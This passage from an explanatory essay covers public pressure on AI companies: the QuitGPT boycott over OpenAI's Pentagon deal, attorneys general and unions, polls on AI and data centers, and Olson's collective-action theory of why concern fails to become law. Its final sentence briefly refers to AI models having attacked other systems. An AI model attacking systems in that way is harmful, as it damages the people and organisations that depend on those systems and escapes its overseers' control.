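A boycott earlier in the year had a faster result. After OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal on February 27, a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their subscriptions. On February 28, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app at almost four times the usual rate, according to the research firm Sensor Tower. Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy," and within days OpenAI added contract language against deliberately using its AI for domestic surveillance of Americans.

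OpenAI faced pressure from employees as well as customers, since staff at OpenAI and Google had publicly backed Anthropic's limits. The effect on the market was small, and ChatGPT was still by far the most popular chatbot in September.

### Attorneys general and unions

State attorneys general have an advantage over protesters because they can investigate and sue companies. In August 2025, 44 of them warned the leading AI companies that they would hold them responsible for knowingly harming children with chatbots. The day after the letter, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT sued OpenAI. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September, and the lawsuit probably influenced that decision at least as much as the letter did.

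The attorneys general also helped defeat the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In May 2025, forty of them, from both parties, asked Congress to reject it, two months before the Senate did. Governors and child safety groups also lobbied against it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had the clearest success, using their power over charitable assets to win conditions on OpenAI's restructuring that they can enforce. Few states have that kind of power over a frontier developer.

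Unions have won binding limits on AI, but mostly from employers that use it. Hollywood writers struck for 148 days in 2023 over pay, AI and other issues. Their contract, which does not bind the companies that build the models, says that studios cannot require a writer to use AI and cannot treat AI-generated text as a writer's work.

Labor has had less success with legislation. California unions sponsored a bill to stop employers from relying only on software to fire or discipline workers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. Unions also disagree about the industry's growth, because construction unions want the jobs data centers bring, while unions of writers, drivers and office workers worry about the jobs AI may replace.

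### What the polls ask

Polls by the Pew Research Center, Gallup, Bowling Green State University (cited by Trapnell) and NBC News (cited by Stanciuc) consistently find that Americans are wary of AI, but the results depend on the question asked. The two polls from 2025 are useful mainly for their wording, because opinion may have changed since.

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | Does "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" make you more concerned or more excited? | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited, 38% equally both |
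| Gallup, spring 2025 | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly? | 80% yes |
| Bowling Green, October 2026 | Do you favor a temporary ban on building new data centers? (Ohio only) | 71% in favor |
| NBC News exit poll, November 2026 | Would you oppose a new data center in your community? | 76% would oppose |
| NBC News exit poll, November 2026 | Were AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in your vote for Congress? | 56% yes |

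The table paraphrases the questions, except for Pew's quoted phrase. Gallup's question is the most useful for policy because it includes a tradeoff. But it doesn't show which rules people want. Someone who says yes might support anything from a privacy law to a ban on training.

The 56 percent figure calls for caution because people tend to call an issue important when a pollster asks about it directly. AI ranked much lower in the earlier survey, which covered 39 issues. The exit poll also combined AI with data centers, so voters angry about their electric bills and voters afraid of human extinction would have given the same answer.

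### Why concern may not become law

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why large groups with a common interest often fail to act on it. Each member benefits from success whether or not they helped, and one person's help makes almost no difference, so people leave the work to others. Small groups are less prone to this because one member may gain enough to make it worth doing all the work alone.

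Suppose a safety law would be worth $50 to each of 200 million adults, or $10 billion in all, and a $20 million campaign would raise its chance of passing by 5 percentage points. The campaign is an excellent investment for the public:

0.05 × $10 billion = $500 million

But someone who gives $20 pays for a millionth of the campaign, and can expect to gain:

0.05 × (1/1,000,000) × $50 = $0.0000025

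Suppose a developer would lose $2 billion under the law. If $20 million of lobbying lowers the law's chances of passing by the same 5 points, it reduces the developer's expected loss by $100 million. The developer would therefore pay for the lobbying even if no other company helped.

Data center opponents have succeeded largely because they are small, local groups, which Olson's theory predicts will organize more easily than large, scattered ones. The noise and water use affect particular neighborhoods, and the officials who can stop a project live nearby. In Clarksville, Arkansas, opponents submitted 425 signatures to force a vote on each of two bond measures. Montminy reports that the campaign for a statewide ban in Ohio needed 413,487, almost a thousand times as many, and missed its deadline.

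It also helps explain why the anger has produced many local bans but no federal safety law. A rule on testing frontier models would protect everyone a little, but no town would notice the difference. An online petition against a Tennessee data center collected more than 500,000 names, but signing one takes almost no effort, and Congress can ignore it.

In other ways, these cases depart from Olson's theory. The AI companies are the kind of small, rich group that Olson expected to act together, yet they have funded opposing campaigns and disagree about what the law should require. Coxon gave up a job at one of the world's most valuable companies for a cause that will benefit him no more than anyone else. Olson knew that some people act on principle, and thought his theory was less useful for explaining groups with moral aims.

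Wealthy donors can also pay for a campaign that its millions of beneficiaries would not fund themselves. The Center for AI Safety has received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose main funder is the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, but the center still organized the November statement. Attorneys general don't need such funding because taxpayers already pay them to act on everyone's behalf.

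Politicians may also do some of this work if they think it wins votes. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that AI companies had underestimated how much the public "despises the data center buildout," and Democrats who campaigned against the buildout won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. After the election, Senator Ed Markey joked about how many subpoenas technology executives were about to receive. Subpoenas could reveal information that companies now withhold from researchers and voters, including what executives knew before their models attacked other systems.
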